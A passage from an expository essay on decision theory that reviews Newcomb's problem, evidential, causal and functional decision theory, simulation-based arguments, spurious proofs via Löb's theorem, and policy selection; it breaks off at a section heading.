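A good overall record creates the conflict only if each person also thinks that the record applies to her. Someone who knows that she is in group A and how the predictor treats that group can work out that her box has a 13.9% chance of being full whatever she does. EDT then recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does. Neal's remedy is to keep the categories secret or use ones that people know little about. He also calculates how much private knowledge should lower a person's confidence in a predictor that is right 70% of the time. Her confidence should fall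 to about 63% if she knows that she is in the smaller of two categories, with a fifth of the population. It should fall to about 56% if she has a trait that the predictor overlooks and only a fifth of people share, such as a headache that came on while she was deliberating. EDT still recommends taking one box at either figure.

### One forecast for everybody

Neal thinks people should take both boxes in this set-up, and he approaches that conclusion through a simpler "impersonal" problem. The predictor watches a sample of a population, such as the adults of Toronto, make the choice. For every later participant, it puts the million in the opaque box if most of the sample took one box, and leaves the box empty if most took two. It truthfully tells these participants that either 80% or 20% of Torontonians take one box, but not which.

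Suppose a participant thinks the two possibilities equally likely and regards herself as a typical Torontonian. Her own choice is then a small piece of evidence about the rest of the city. If she takes one box, the probability that the box is full is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

and if she takes two, the same calculation gives 0.2. By EDT, one-boxing is worth $800,000 and two-boxing $201,000.

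Yet every participant finds the same thing in the opaque box, so whichever way the survey came out, the people who took both boxes go home with $1,000 more than the people who took one. The one-boxers' usual challenge to two-boxers, "If you're so clever, why aren't you rich?", therefore makes no sense in Toronto. One-boxers there merely expect to be rich, because each of them takes her own choice as a sign of what the majority did.

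EDT also has the awkward consequence that the participant should refuse a free look inside the opaque box before choosing, although looking cannot change what is in it. Suppose that wanting to look tells her nothing about other Torontonians. Under EDT, she should take both boxes once she has looked, so looking is worth $501,000 on even odds, while taking one box without looking is worth $800,000. The philosopher John Pollock discussed a similar case in which a gene influences both the choice and the forecast, and a $500 test would reveal it. Pollock held that she would take both boxes whatever the test showed, so she should save the $500 and take both boxes now. Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, replies that the test result changes her problem, because her choice is then no longer a sign of what is in the box. His position is consistent, but it implies that she should be willing to pay up to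 about $299,000 to avoid looking.

### The case for taking both boxes

The personal version needs a further argument, since there the one-boxers are richer on average. Neal starts from a version of the smoking example in which a lesion causes both the cancer and the craving, and cigarettes do no harm. Almost everyone agrees with CDT that Susan, who enjoys smoking, should smoke. Defenders of EDT can agree by arguing that Susan already feels the craving, so smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion. Neal then changes the example to rule out this reply. Now everyone enjoys smoking equally and knows the same facts, and the lesion works by inclining people towards a decision rule, such as CDT, that recommends smoking. Susan has no craving to provide earlier evidence of the lesion, so EDT recommends that she abstain. Neal thinks she should still smoke, but grants that this is an intuitive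 judgement that an advocate of EDT might not share.

Neal then imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in their churches, their cooking and the books they grew up with. The predictor may be using library loans, restaurant bills or bowling scores, and it is right 80% of the time. A woman about to take both boxes expects the opaque one to be empty, but she doesn't know why her choice and the prediction tend to match. Neal argues that if she knew the full explanation, she would see that taking both boxes left her $1,000 better off. He argues that since this holds for each of the countless possible explanations, it also holds when she doesn't know which is correct.

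This is the dominance argument again, and a one-boxer who rejected it before need not accept it now. But the detailed set-up adds an explanation of where the one-boxers' money comes from. In the table above, two-boxers earn $1,000 more than one-boxers within group A and within group B. One-boxers are ahead overall only because so many of them belong to group B. A member of group A who switches to one box stays in group A and loses $1,000.

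A lifelong policy of one-boxing would not move her into group B either. Policy-level evaluation favoured one-boxing in Newcomb's problem on the assumption that the forecast depends on the agent's rule, but here it depends on her height and birthplace. "The results expected from having a policy" can therefore mean either the results the policy is evidence of or the results that adopting it causes. People with a one-boxing policy average $770,000, but adopting the policy costs $1,000. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) draws the same distinction for a predictor that reads the agent's genes at birth. An adult who commits herself to one-boxing does not change that forecast, even though her commitment is evidence that the predictor forecast one-boxing.

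### When the forecast responds to the decision theory

Some clues, unlike height, result from how the agent makes decisions. A borrower has a record of repaid loans because she had a policy of repaying, and the way she talks about money may reveal how she thinks. Sjölander includes such clues in a causal model of Newcomb's problem. In the model, background traits influence both a person's decision theory and the forecast, as in the town of Norwegians and Italians. The decision theory also influences the forecast, through signs such as eye movements, body language and brain activity.

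Sjölander compares decision theories from the standpoint of a policy-maker who could bring up a whole population to follow one of them, and who wants people to win as much as possible on average. Let x be the sure sum and z the prize. Let t(CDT) be the chance that the predictor forecasts two-boxing if everyone follows CDT, and t(EDT) the chance if everyone follows EDT. Followers of CDT take both boxes and, provided the predictor is accurate enough, followers of EDT take one, so the average winnings are

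- under CDT: x + z × (1 − t(CDT))
- under EDT: z × (1 − t(EDT))

CDT does better only if t(CDT) − t(EDT) is less than x/z. With $1,000 and $1,000,000 that ratio is 0.001. If teaching people EDT instead of CDT makes a forecast of two-boxing less likely by more than a tenth of a percentage point, the policy-maker should teach EDT. (More exactly, the policy-maker should teach any theory that recommends one box, since Sjölander assumes that theories recommending the same action attract the same forecast.)

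This condition concerns how much the forecasts would change if people decided differently, not the predictor's past accuracy, which measures how well forecasts match choices in the population as it is. A predictor that relied on height and birthplace might be right 77% of the time and not respond at all to a change of decision theory. CDT would then win by $1,000. Sjölander also proves a general result that CDT does at least as well as EDT whenever people's beliefs are correct and their decision theory affects their winnings only through what they do. A predictor that picks up on people's decision theory violates the second assumption.

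The outcome also depends on whether one person changes or everybody does. A single Torontonian who becomes a one-boxer doesn't change the survey result and loses $1,000. But if, before the survey, a policy-maker teaches the whole city to take one box, the predictor fills the box for everyone. In the impersonal problem, one-boxing is therefore better by Sjölander's standard, but two-boxing is better for each participant individually. The standard concerns what it would be good for people to have learned, so causal decision theorists can accept it and still take both boxes when the time comes.

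### Could the agent be the simulation?

Neal argues that categories can take a predictor only so far. A person's choice may turn on whether an old memory happens to surface, or whether her pencil breaks in the middle of a calculation. To be right about such people 99.99% of the time, the predictor would have to scan her brain in detail and run a simulation of her deliberating in a simulated room, faster than real time, before she gets to the real one. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy. A coarser one might be good enough, but nobody knows. (Copying a program that runs on an ordinary digital computer is easy by comparison.)

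Suppose it can be done, and suppose also that whatever works the way a mind works is conscious, as functionalists in the philosophy of mind believe. Then the simulated woman is having the same thoughts as the real one, and neither can tell which of them she is. This gives her a reason to take one box that CDT can accept:

- If she is the real person, the boxes are already filled, and leaving the clear one behind costs $1,000.
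- If she is the simulation, her choice *causes* the predictor to fill the opaque box or leave it empty, so taking one box is worth $1,000,000 to the real person.

If she has credence 1/2 that she is in the simulation, one-boxing gains an expected $500,000 from that case and loses an expected $500 from the case where she is not, a net advantage of $499,500. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever her credence that she is in the simulation is above 1 in 1,001.

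The calculation assumes that the simulated woman cares how much money the real one takes home. If she cares only about what happens to herself, she has something to win or lose only if she is real, and CDT goes back to recommending both boxes. Neal considers such indifference bizarre and perhaps incoherent. The simulation has the real woman's memories and plans and can never rule out being her, and people routinely care about future selves who will differ from them at least as much as the simulation differs from the real woman. This is persuasive about most people, though an agent could coherently want money only for whoever is making this very choice. In the usual statement of the problem, the person cares only about the money she receives, which leaves open whether she would care about the real woman's money if she were the simulation.

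On this basis, Neal holds that CDT gives the right answer in every case. One-boxing seems most compelling when the predictor is almost never wrong, but only a simulation could be that accurate, and CDT also recommends taking one box when the predictor uses a simulation. When the predictor is merely good, it must be using categories, and people should take both boxes.

A predictor can learn how someone decides without sorting her by birthplace or creating a second conscious person. For example, a shrewd interviewer who listens to her reason about debts and promises may predict her choices correctly 80% of the time. The prediction depends on how she decides, so one-boxers do better by Sjölander's standard. But she has no reason to think she exists only in the interviewer's head, so under CDT she should still take both boxes. Most real predictors of people, including colleagues deciding whether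 to lend money, probably fall somewhere between sorting and simulation.

### Several unreliable simulations

If one simulation is unreliable, the predictor might run three and go with the majority. Neal shows that always taking one box is then not quite the best policy. Suppose the real woman and her three simulations each independently take both boxes with probability t. The chance that at least two simulations take both is 3t² − 2t³. When t is small, this is much smaller than t, the real woman's chance of picking up the extra $1,000. The best value of t is about one in 6,000, which raises her expected winnings by eight cents above the million.

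Sjölander derives a general rule for policies of this sort. Between the extremes of never and always two-boxing, the best policy raises t, the chance of two-boxing, until the chance of a two-boxing forecast is rising x/z times as fast as t. With three simulations, that means 6t(1 − t) = 0.001, which gives Neal's figure.

Tossing coins gains the woman only eight cents, but Neal argues that the gain counts against a common defence of one-boxing, which treats her and her simulations as in effect one person who must make one choice. Randomising helps only because they can choose differently.

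CDT endorses the same policy from the inside. The woman has a credence of 3/4 that she is one of the simulations, and a simulation's choice matters only if the other two disagree, which has probability 2t(1 − t). The advantage of taking one box is therefore

3/4 × 2t(1 − t) × $1,000,000 − 1/4 × $1,000

which is zero at the best value of t, leaving her content to randomise. Unfortunately it is negative when t is 1. If she expects her other selves always to take both boxes, no single simulation can swing the vote, and CDT tells her to take both as well. She then has a policy that CDT approves of at every step, and it earns her $1,000.

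### Paying $101 to receive $100

Another example is a harder test of the argument from simulation. Suppose Omega asks everyone for $101, and has already given $100 to each person it predicted would pay. Paying is a bad policy because it loses $1 every time. If Omega predicts by running one simulation, the argument gives the right answer, since paying gains $100 with probability 1/2 and costs $101 with probability 1/2, an average loss of 50 cents.

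Now let Omega run two simulations for safety, and pay the $100 only if both of them hand over the money. A woman who expects to pay now has a credence of 2/3 that she is a simulation, and reasons that paying is worth

2/3 × $100 − 1/3 × $101 = $33

The policy of paying still loses $1, but now two simulations each count the same $100 as the result of their own payment. Each is right that its refusal would forfeit the money if the other pays, but the three of them would do better if they all refused. If she had started out expecting to refuse, the same argument would have supported refusing, because a simulation that pays alone achieves nothing. CDT therefore endorses either policy once she has it. Comparing the policies directly shows that refusing is better, at $0 against −$1, and doesn't require her to know which of the three she is.

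### Can CDT always recover the best policy?

Cooper and colleagues ask how far the simulation argument extends. They look for beliefs under which CDT would endorse the *ex ante* optimal policy, specifically beliefs about whether one is in the real situation or in a prediction. The *ex ante* optimal policy is the one that policy-level evaluation picks when it counts the evidence a policy gives about forecasts as well as the policy's effects.

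If a predictor is imperfect, it can be unclear how likely the agent should think it is that it is a simulation. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin. On tails, it simulates the agent and acts on the result. On heads, it decides at random whether to fill the opaque box, so its predictions are right 75% of the time overall. The agent chooses once if the coin lands heads and twice, counting the simulation, if it lands tails. The Sleeping Beauty problem has the same structure, since a coin toss determines whether someone wakes once or twice, with no memory of the other waking. "Halfers" keep the probability of tails at 1/2, which gives the agent a 1/4 chance of being the simulation. "Thirders" weight each outcome by the number of times the agent would face the choice in it, which makes the chance 1/3.

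CDT recommends one-boxing on either view, but only the thirders' credences give an advantage that matches the difference in value between the two policies. With their credences, one-boxing is better by 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000, or about $332,667, per choice. The agent faces the choice 1.5 times on average, so the total advantage is $499,000, which is the gap between the one-boxing policy ($750,000) and the two-boxing policy ($251,000). The halfers' credences give an advantage of $249,250 per choice, or only $373,875 in total.

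The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1997 that this agreement holds whenever the agent's situation contains only exact copies of it. If the agent assigns credences as thirders do, CDT endorses the ex ante optimal policy. Cooper and colleagues extend the result to predictors and other agents that respond to the policy in more complicated ways. They prove it for any response that could come from running a fixed number of simulations and acting on what the simulations do. For any other continuous response, they construct a series of simulation models that approximate it more and more closely, and the best policies in those models approach the best policy in the original problem. If the response is also smooth, the agent can use a model that is accurate only for small departures from the policy it expects to follow, because CDT requires no more accuracy than that.

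"Endorses" here means that the policy is ratifiable, like the ones that Bell and colleagues' learners settle on. Cooper and colleagues show that their method endorses exactly those policies for which shifting a little probability towards any action brings no first-order gain. The best policy always passes this test, but so do policies that are only better than similar ones, and a policy that is worse than all similar ones can pass too.

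One of their own examples shows how much this lets in. Dorothea and her twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each must decide whether to stay silent or testify against the other. Theodora decides twice, with her memory wiped in between, and has to stay silent both times for it to count. Dorothea believes that each of Theodora's decisions works as if Theodora had run three simulations of her and followed the majority five times in six. She therefore gives a probability of 6/7 to being one of six simulations. CDT then endorses three policies:

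| Chance that Dorothea stays silent | Her expected payoff |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.08 |
| about 36% | 1.68 |
| about 88% | 2.19 |

Dorothea's best available policy is to stay silent 88% of the time, and her worst is to stay silent 36% of the time. So the answer to the question in their title is yes, CDT can rationalise the best policy, but here it also rationalises the worst. To tell which is which, Dorothea has to evaluate the policies themselves by calculating the expected payoff of each.

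The construction also fails outright in two kinds of problem. One arises when the agent and its simulation cannot randomise independently. Suppose an agent can buy one of two boxes for $1, or buy neither. The predictor simulates the agent and puts $3 in whichever box the simulation did not buy, or in a box at random if the simulation bought neither. If the agent and its simulation can randomise independently, the best policy is to pick a box at random, for an average profit of 50 cents. If their random choices always match, a buyer always gets an empty box, so the best policy is to buy nothing. But CDT does not support that policy, because an agent that expects to buy nothing also expects $3 in one of the boxes, and if there is any chance that it is the real agent, buying a box appears to gain it 50 cents on average.

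The other failure arises when the predictor's response changes abruptly with the agent's probability of choosing an action. Suppose the predictor fills Newcomb's opaque box if and only if the agent's chance of one-boxing is at least 99%. The best policy is to one-box exactly 99% of the time, which secures the million and occasionally the extra $1,000. CDT will endorse this mixture only if the two actions look equally good, which they might if the agent has a particular credence in being the prediction. If the clear box held $2,000 instead, the best policy would be the same, but the actions would no longer look equally good unless that credence depended on how much money was at stake. Cooper and colleagues prove the stronger result that, in at least one problem with a discontinuous response, no reasonable beliefs of this kind lead CDT to endorse the best policy. By "reasonable" they mean that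 the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, and none to being in a situation that could not occur.

### Predictors that do not run the agent

A predictor can also reason about an agent without simulating it. A friend may predict that a woman will repay a debt because she would be ashamed not to, and someone with access to a program's code may be able to prove what it will output without running it. Neal remarks that even a detailed simulation of the woman, if it were not conscious, should be treated like a prediction based on the category of person she belongs to, because she would know that she was not the simulation. On this view, CDT recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem however closely the prediction follows her reasoning.

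Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent might identify with the prediction anyway, because something certain to match her choice is as good as a copy of her for the purpose of choosing. They also show that the mathematics works without any simulations. In their method, Generalised Generalised Thirding, the agent gives each part of the world that depends on her policy a weight related to how strongly that part responds to it. The resulting credences take the place of credences about being a simulation, and CDT again endorses the best policy whenever the response is smooth.

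However, it is hard to regard these numbers as beliefs about anything, because infinitely many sets of them fit the same problem. In the standard Newcomb's problem, the agent may assign a credence of 1/2 to being the prediction and suppose that its choice completely determines the forecast. It may equally well assign 2/3 and suppose that its choice moves the forecast only halfway. One-boxing comes out ahead by $499,500 on the first set of beliefs and by $333,000 on the second, and no fact about the predictor makes either set correct. Without a real simulation, there isn't even a fact about how many copies exist. The credences only describe how the forecast would vary with the agent's policy, and an agent that knows this can compare the policies directly.

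Whether anyone is running a copy of the agent therefore matters a great deal in CDT but hardly at all in policy-level evaluation, which requires only a forecast that would have been different if the agent decided differently. The friend's forecast, based on the borrower's sense of shame, meets this condition if the friend is right about how she thinks, but a forecast based on her height does not.

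## What changes when a decision procedure's output changes

To say that a forecast would have been different if the agent had decided differently, we need to know what else changes with the decision. This seems manageable for a person like the borrower, but it is harder for a program. A program with fixed code and a fixed input has only one possible output, and which output it gives is a mathematical fact. Asking what would happen if it gave a different one is a little like asking what would happen if 7 were not prime. Policy-level evaluation still requires an answer to this question for each policy being ranked.

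### The world as a program

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai treats the world as a program that contains the agent's program, S, as a subroutine. If S returns Y instead of Z on some input, every part of the world program that calls S with that input receives Y, and one can trace how this changes the rest of the run. Dai calls these changes the *computational consequences* of the choice.

This kind of tracing can miss predictors. Omega may have its own routine, S′, which shares no code with S but always gives the same output. Omega's prediction then depends on S's output even though the world program never calls S to make it. Dai calls such effects *logical consequences*, and they include looser relations, such as a routine that returns only the first digit of S's output. The relation is generally called *logical dependence*, meaning that two computations give matching results because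 they compute the same or related functions, with no causal influence between them.

Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, uses Newcomb's problem to show how hard logical dependence can be to spot. In the simplest version, the world program calls the agent twice, once to fill the opaque box and once to pay out. The agent is a fixed program rather than an input that can be varied, so replacing both calls with its code would give a program that has no inputs and computes a single number. In Nesov's second version, the world program fills the box by calling a different program, which gives the same output as the agent but otherwise doesn't resemble it. Anyone who searches for copies of the agent's code will find only the call that pays out, conclude that the agent controls only what it takes, and recommend two-boxing.

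Nesov therefore wants the agent to work out which parts of the world depend on its decision. The number that the world program computes may be fixed, but the agent does not know it yet, and it can make statements about its own decision true by deciding. Suppose the agent proves that the program returns 1,000,000 if it takes one box and 1,000 if it takes both. It then takes one box, and that decision determines what the program returns.

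### Taking $5 instead of $10

Nesov's agent relies on sentences of the form "if I do A, I get U". In formal logic, such a sentence is false only if the agent does A and gets something other than U, so if the agent doesn't do A, the sentence is true whatever U is. An agent that could prove it would not take some action could therefore prove both that the action pays nothing and that it pays a billion dollars.

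*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows how this can lead an agent to choose badly even between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The world program pays the agent the value of the bill it takes. The agent knows its own code and the world program's, and it spends a long time looking for a proof of a sentence that gives a payoff for each action. If it finds a proof of one that gives the $5 bill the higher payoff, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. One would expect it to find no such proof.

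Unfortunately it does, because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955. Suppose a system of axioms can prove that *if* it has a proof of a certain sentence, then the sentence is true. According to the theorem, the system can then prove the sentence itself. Let the sentence be

L: if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0.

The argument runs as follows:

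1. Suppose L has a proof.
2. Given enough time, the agent finds it. L gives the $5 bill the higher payoff, so the agent takes the $5.
3. The world program pays $5, which makes the first half of L true.
4. The agent does not take the $10, so the second half of L is true as well, just as it would be with any other figure in place of $0.
5. Therefore, if L has a proof, L is true. The agent's axioms are strong enough to prove this, since steps 1 to 4 use only the code of the two programs.
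6. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove L.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agent has made no logical error, and everything it proved is true. The sentence about the $10 is true because the agent leaves the $10 alone. Researchers call such a proof *spurious*. Thinking for longer does not help, because an agent with little time would have given up the search and taken the $10. Other people could also exploit the weakness. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, describes an agent that acts on any valid proof it receives from outside, so a malicious supplier can give it one that is valid but spurious.

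Demski and Garrabrant concede that their agent is lopsided, since finding a proof can only lead it to take the $5. A fairer agent would look for proofs about both actions, shortest first, and take the action with the better proven outcome. In this simple world it takes the $10, because the genuine proofs are very short. But if someone rewrites the world program to do the same thing in a more complicated way, the genuine proofs get longer while the spurious one stays about the same length, so the agent may find the spurious one first.

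*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* shows another way short proofs can mislead. In its example, action 2 gives the agent 5. Action 1 gives it 10 if the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent, as mathematicians believe, and 0 otherwise. The agent takes action 1 only if those axioms prove that action 1 would yield 10. Any such proof could be turned into a proof that the axioms are consistent, and Gödel showed that the axioms can prove their own consistency only if they are inconsistent. A fairly short proof therefore shows that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0. Yet it is natural to say that action 1 would have yielded 10, since the axioms are in fact consistent.

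### Attempts to repair the agent

The $5 argument works only if the agent knows the order in which it searches for proofs. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, explains that the agent must be able to tell that a spurious proof about the $10, if one exists, would be found before the legitimate one. Nesov suggested a remedy known as "playing chicken with the universe". Before doing anything else, the agent checks whether it can prove that it will *not* take some action, and if it can, it takes that action at once. Any such proof would have a false conclusion, so axioms that prove only truths cannot produce one. The rule therefore blocks the spurious proof even though the agent never has to act on it.

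Benson-Tilsen proved that, for simple agents that know their search order, this rule is essentially the only remedy that works in every case. (An equivalent method is to search first, for each action, for a proof that it yields the best possible payoff.) The drawback is that the agent deliberately prevents itself from knowing what it will do. Benson-Tilsen leaves open whether an agent that can edit its own code would keep the rule, and it is also unclear how to adapt the rule to an agent that uses probabilities. A commenter on *A solution to spurious counterfactuals* points out that later agents based on provability logic work without the rule.

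Demski and Garrabrant doubt that a little uncertainty about its own actions, like the uncertainty people have, would protect a machine. Suppose a robot always takes the left path. It knows that it might go right if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, but then it would be insane and many other things would go wrong. If the robot goes left because going right looks so bad, it is judging the right-hand path by what would happen if it were broken.

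An agent that occasionally tries actions at random gets real data, but only about what happens when others can't predict the action. This data can mislead the agent when it evaluates a policy, because others may be able to predict what the policy will do. Suppose the agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. Stealing once, on a random impulse that nobody could have predicted, might turn out very well for the agent. But if its policy were to steal, the interviewer would see that in the code and not hire it.

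Choosing between the two bills is easy for a designer outside the problem, who can put one agent after another into the world program and see what each earns. Demski and Garrabrant argue that this setup already solves most of the problem, because the designer has divided the world into an agent and a hole where the agent goes. The agent has only one world, which already contains it.

### Setting the output of a function

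*Functional decision theory* (FDT) is the view that an agent should choose as if setting the output of its decision function wherever that function is computed. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with two working calculators on opposite sides of the world, which both answer 7336 when asked for 6288 + 1048. Neither influences the other, but anyone who imagines one giving a different answer while still working correctly has to imagine the other giving it too. If both calculators happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, and the other would still be pink if one were green. FDT treats a good predictor's relation to the agent like the relation between the two answers, and a gene's relation to the agent more like the relation between the two colours.

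The method borrows the diagrams that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed for reasoning about causes. Each node in the diagram is a variable, and an arrow runs from one node to another that depends on it. To *intervene* on a node is to cut the arrows leading into it, give it a chosen value, and recalculate everything downstream while leaving the rest alone. Causal decision theory (CDT) intervenes on the agent's act. FDT adds a node for the output of the decision function and intervenes there. In symbols, with V for the value of the outcome,

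CDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(Act = a))

FDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(F = a))

where F is the output of the agent's decision function on what it has observed.

In Newcomb's problem, F has one arrow to the act and another to the forecast, which determines what is in the opaque box. Setting F therefore affects both the act and the forecast. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the chance that the opaque box is full is 0.99 when F is set to "one box" and 0.01 when it is set to "both boxes". The expected winnings are the same as under evidential decision theory (EDT), and FDT recommends taking one box.

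Yudkowsky and Soares argue that EDT and FDT disagree about whether someone should smoke if a lesion causes both her craving to smoke and cancer. Under EDT, she should abstain. In FDT's diagram, no arrow runs from F to the lesion, so her chance of cancer is the same for either output and she should smoke.

FDT also treats observations differently from CDT. When the agent sees that the large transparent box is full, CDT adjusts the probabilities in the diagram to match. FDT instead intervenes on a different node, the function's output *given the sight of a full box*. Since Omega's forecast depends on exactly that node, FDT recommends leaving the $1,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that ranks whole policies, as updateless decision theory does, but the difference matters only in some problems with several agents.)

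Once the diagram exists, the rest is routine. A correspondent quoted in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), a post from MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky and Soares worked, suggested that FDT is best seen as a way of writing down problems that contain good predictors, after which standard methods give the right answer. But someone has to decide where the arrows go. Pearl worked out how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for logical ones. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem in their theory. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which also argues for FDT, acknowledges that a full statement of the theory needs an account of "logical counterfactuals and algorithmic similarity".

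### Supposing the impossible

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a journal and later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He sees no good way to set F to an output that the function does not give, because that means supposing something mathematically false. When mathematicians suppose a falsehood, as in a proof by contradiction, they accept whatever follows from it, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. By that reasoning, if FDT recommended taking two boxes, the opaque box would be empty and would also hold a million dollars.

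Schwarz adds that the agent's probabilities would stop making sense. She presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic while supposing the false output, even though those axioms imply that the function does not give that output. It is also unclear what else she should hold fixed when she imagines FDT giving another answer in this problem. If its answers to other problems change too, she might choose an act here because of the benefits of a different act in another problem.

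Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though it may well be true. FDT also only requires supposing how someone's prediction would change with the agent's output, which people do fairly well. This reply helps an agent that has not yet worked out what it will do, but it helps less if the agent already knows. An agent choosing between $5 and $10 goes wrong precisely when it can prove too much about itself.

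Schwarz wonders why the agent doesn't instead suppose something possible, namely "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem". Other people do choose A, so this supposition doesn't contradict any mathematics. What a predictor would have forecast is then an ordinary question about how the predictor works. This seems a good substitute where someone has studied the agent, but less so where two agents reached the same way of thinking independently. If two species on opposite sides of the universe have each discovered the same decision theory, supposing that one agent is of a different kind gives no reason to suppose that her distant counterpart is too, whereas FDT treats their choices as linked.

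### When do two processes compute the same function?

The philosopher William MacAskill raises a different objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). His example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one does not, but is otherwise identical. If the minus sign has its usual meaning in that country, the two machines compute different functions. If its meaning is reversed there, they compute the same function in different notation. MacAskill thinks that no fact beyond such conventions settles whether the functions are the same. Whether a predictor has run the agent's algorithm would then depend on how someone chooses to interpret the predictor's symbols, and so would FDT's advice.

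A permissive definition of "same algorithm" can count unrelated processes as instances of the agent's algorithm, because with enough freedom in matching physical states to steps of a computation, one can find almost any computation almost anywhere. If some process in the US economy happened to match the agent's algorithm, then imagining a different output would mean imagining a different economy, even though the economy has nothing to do with the choice between one box and two.

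MacAskill also points out that many predictors don't run anything like the agent's algorithm. One might only know that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. FDT would presumably treat this as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes, although the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on the predictor's method. Abram Demski suggested to MacAskill that defenders of FDT could accept this result. They probably should, because a forecast based on nationality, like the forecasts based on height and birthplace, would not change if the agent decided differently.

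But accepting it means that FDT's advice must switch somewhere between the crude predictor and the full simulation, perhaps because of a tiny physical change. Defenders reply that every theory of this sort has sharp switches. If one action is worth 0.999 and another is worth 1, a small change can reverse the recommendation. CDT's advice also flips when a slight change in the odds makes one causal story more likely than another. This answers the complaint about sharpness, but not the one that nobody has said where the switch is.

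A pragmatic version of FDT, put forward in 2026, gives up on defining "same algorithm" in the abstract. It counts two processes as equivalent for the agent's purposes if relabelling the inputs and outputs of one turns its behaviour into that of the other. The two calculators pass, since adding or removing a minus sign turns one set of answers into the other. The relabelling must also be one that the agent can understand and profit from, which excludes the US economy. An agent that finds no such match falls back on CDT. Its advice then varies with the predictor:

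| What the predictor does | What the pragmatic version recommends |
|---|---|
| Goes by nationality | Take both boxes |
| Relies on a shrewd but limited gut feeling | Usually take both |
| Simulates the agent | Take one box |
| Simulates an agent that can tell when it is in a simulation | Take one box if simulated, both if real |

The same proposal treats a predictor as another player in a game, who responds to the agent's whole strategy. Game theorists compare strategies by how other players respond to them, and they don't need impossible worlds for this.

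This is closer to how people reason about predictors, and it deals well with the calculators, but it doesn't remove the original question. A relabelling that fits everything the agent has done so far might be a coincidence, and the agent can benefit from it only if the match would still hold if it decided differently. The proposal rejects a gene-reading predictor because nobody has seen the gene change with the decision. That is a sensible test, but it is still a judgement about what would have happened otherwise. In the game-theoretic version, whoever writes down the table of responses makes that judgement. In 2026 the blogger Bentham's Bulldog pressed the calculator objection again in *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, and *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a defence of FDT written in response, leaves the question of definition to others.

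### An agent that can simulate its predictor

Suppose the agent has a faster computer than the predictor, but the predictor is better at proving things. The predictor works out by reasoning what the agent will do. The agent can run the predictor's whole program and learn what is in the opaque box before choosing. Contributors to LessWrong discussed this problem, called *agent simulates predictor*, in 2011.

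The extra computing power harms the agent. Once the agent knows what the box holds, it takes both boxes because doing so is worth $1,000 more. The predictor can foresee this and leaves the box empty. The agent ends up with $1,000, while a slower agent that had to choose without knowing the contents might have received $1 million.

The agent simulates the predictor, finds the box empty, and so proves that one-boxing pays $0, not that it pays $1,000,000. The discussion of *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* notes that the agent may have an excuse, because its axioms do not establish that the predictor's stronger axioms are consistent. If the agent has no reason to trust the predictor's proofs, perhaps it ought to take both boxes. The result is still worrying because the agent's calculations never include the true cost of two-boxing.

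The problem resembles the one with transparent boxes, except that the agent learns the contents by thinking instead of looking. An agent that does not update on its observations can still do badly if it updates on the results of its own reasoning.

### Deciding after a little thought

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski proposes that an agent choose a policy before thinking very hard. The agent first briefly runs a *logical inductor*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. The agent uses these rough probabilities to choose a policy. It then runs the inductor for much longer and follows the policy in deciding how to use the results.

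An agent that can simulate its predictor still chooses its policy at an early stage, before it has had time to work out what the predictor did. The contents of the box are then uncertain and appear correlated with the choice of policy, so the best policy looks like "take one box, whatever I later work out". If the predictor has time to reproduce that early stage, it can see which policy the agent chose and fill the box.

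An agent using this method also takes the $10, because it occasionally tries other policies and learns what they earn. It pays in a version of counterfactual mugging where the coin is replaced by a mathematical fact, such as whether some distant digit of π is even, provided the digit is too hard to compute in the early stage. If that stage were longer, the agent could compute the digit and refuse to pay. Shortening the stage lets the method handle more cases of this kind, but the agent chooses its policy while its beliefs are still poor and takes longer to arrive at sensible policies in general.

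Demski calls the method "a dirty trick" and thinks it fails in at least one problem, Troll Bridge. A troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it as one of its random trials and otherwise leaves it alone, so crossing on purpose would be safe. Demski sketches a proof, again using Löb's theorem, that the agent eventually convinces itself that crossing is a bad idea, however slowly the early stage grows. From then on it crosses only at random, and the bridge blows up each time, so its experience seems to confirm the belief.

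Demski concludes that there may be no single correct account of what would change with the agent's output. Each amount of thinking gives a different account, and some are more useful than others. The agent has to choose its policy late enough to know roughly how predictors behave but before it knows what this predictor did, and Demski has no general rule for finding that moment.

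## Outcomes that depend on the procedure and not on its output

Policy-level evaluation gives each policy a single value, which makes sense only if all agents with that policy can expect the same results. The agent-simulates-predictor problem gives some reason to doubt that they can. A quick agent and a slow one might both take one box, but if the predictor can follow only the quick agent's reasoning, only that agent will find the million.

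### What a payoff can depend on

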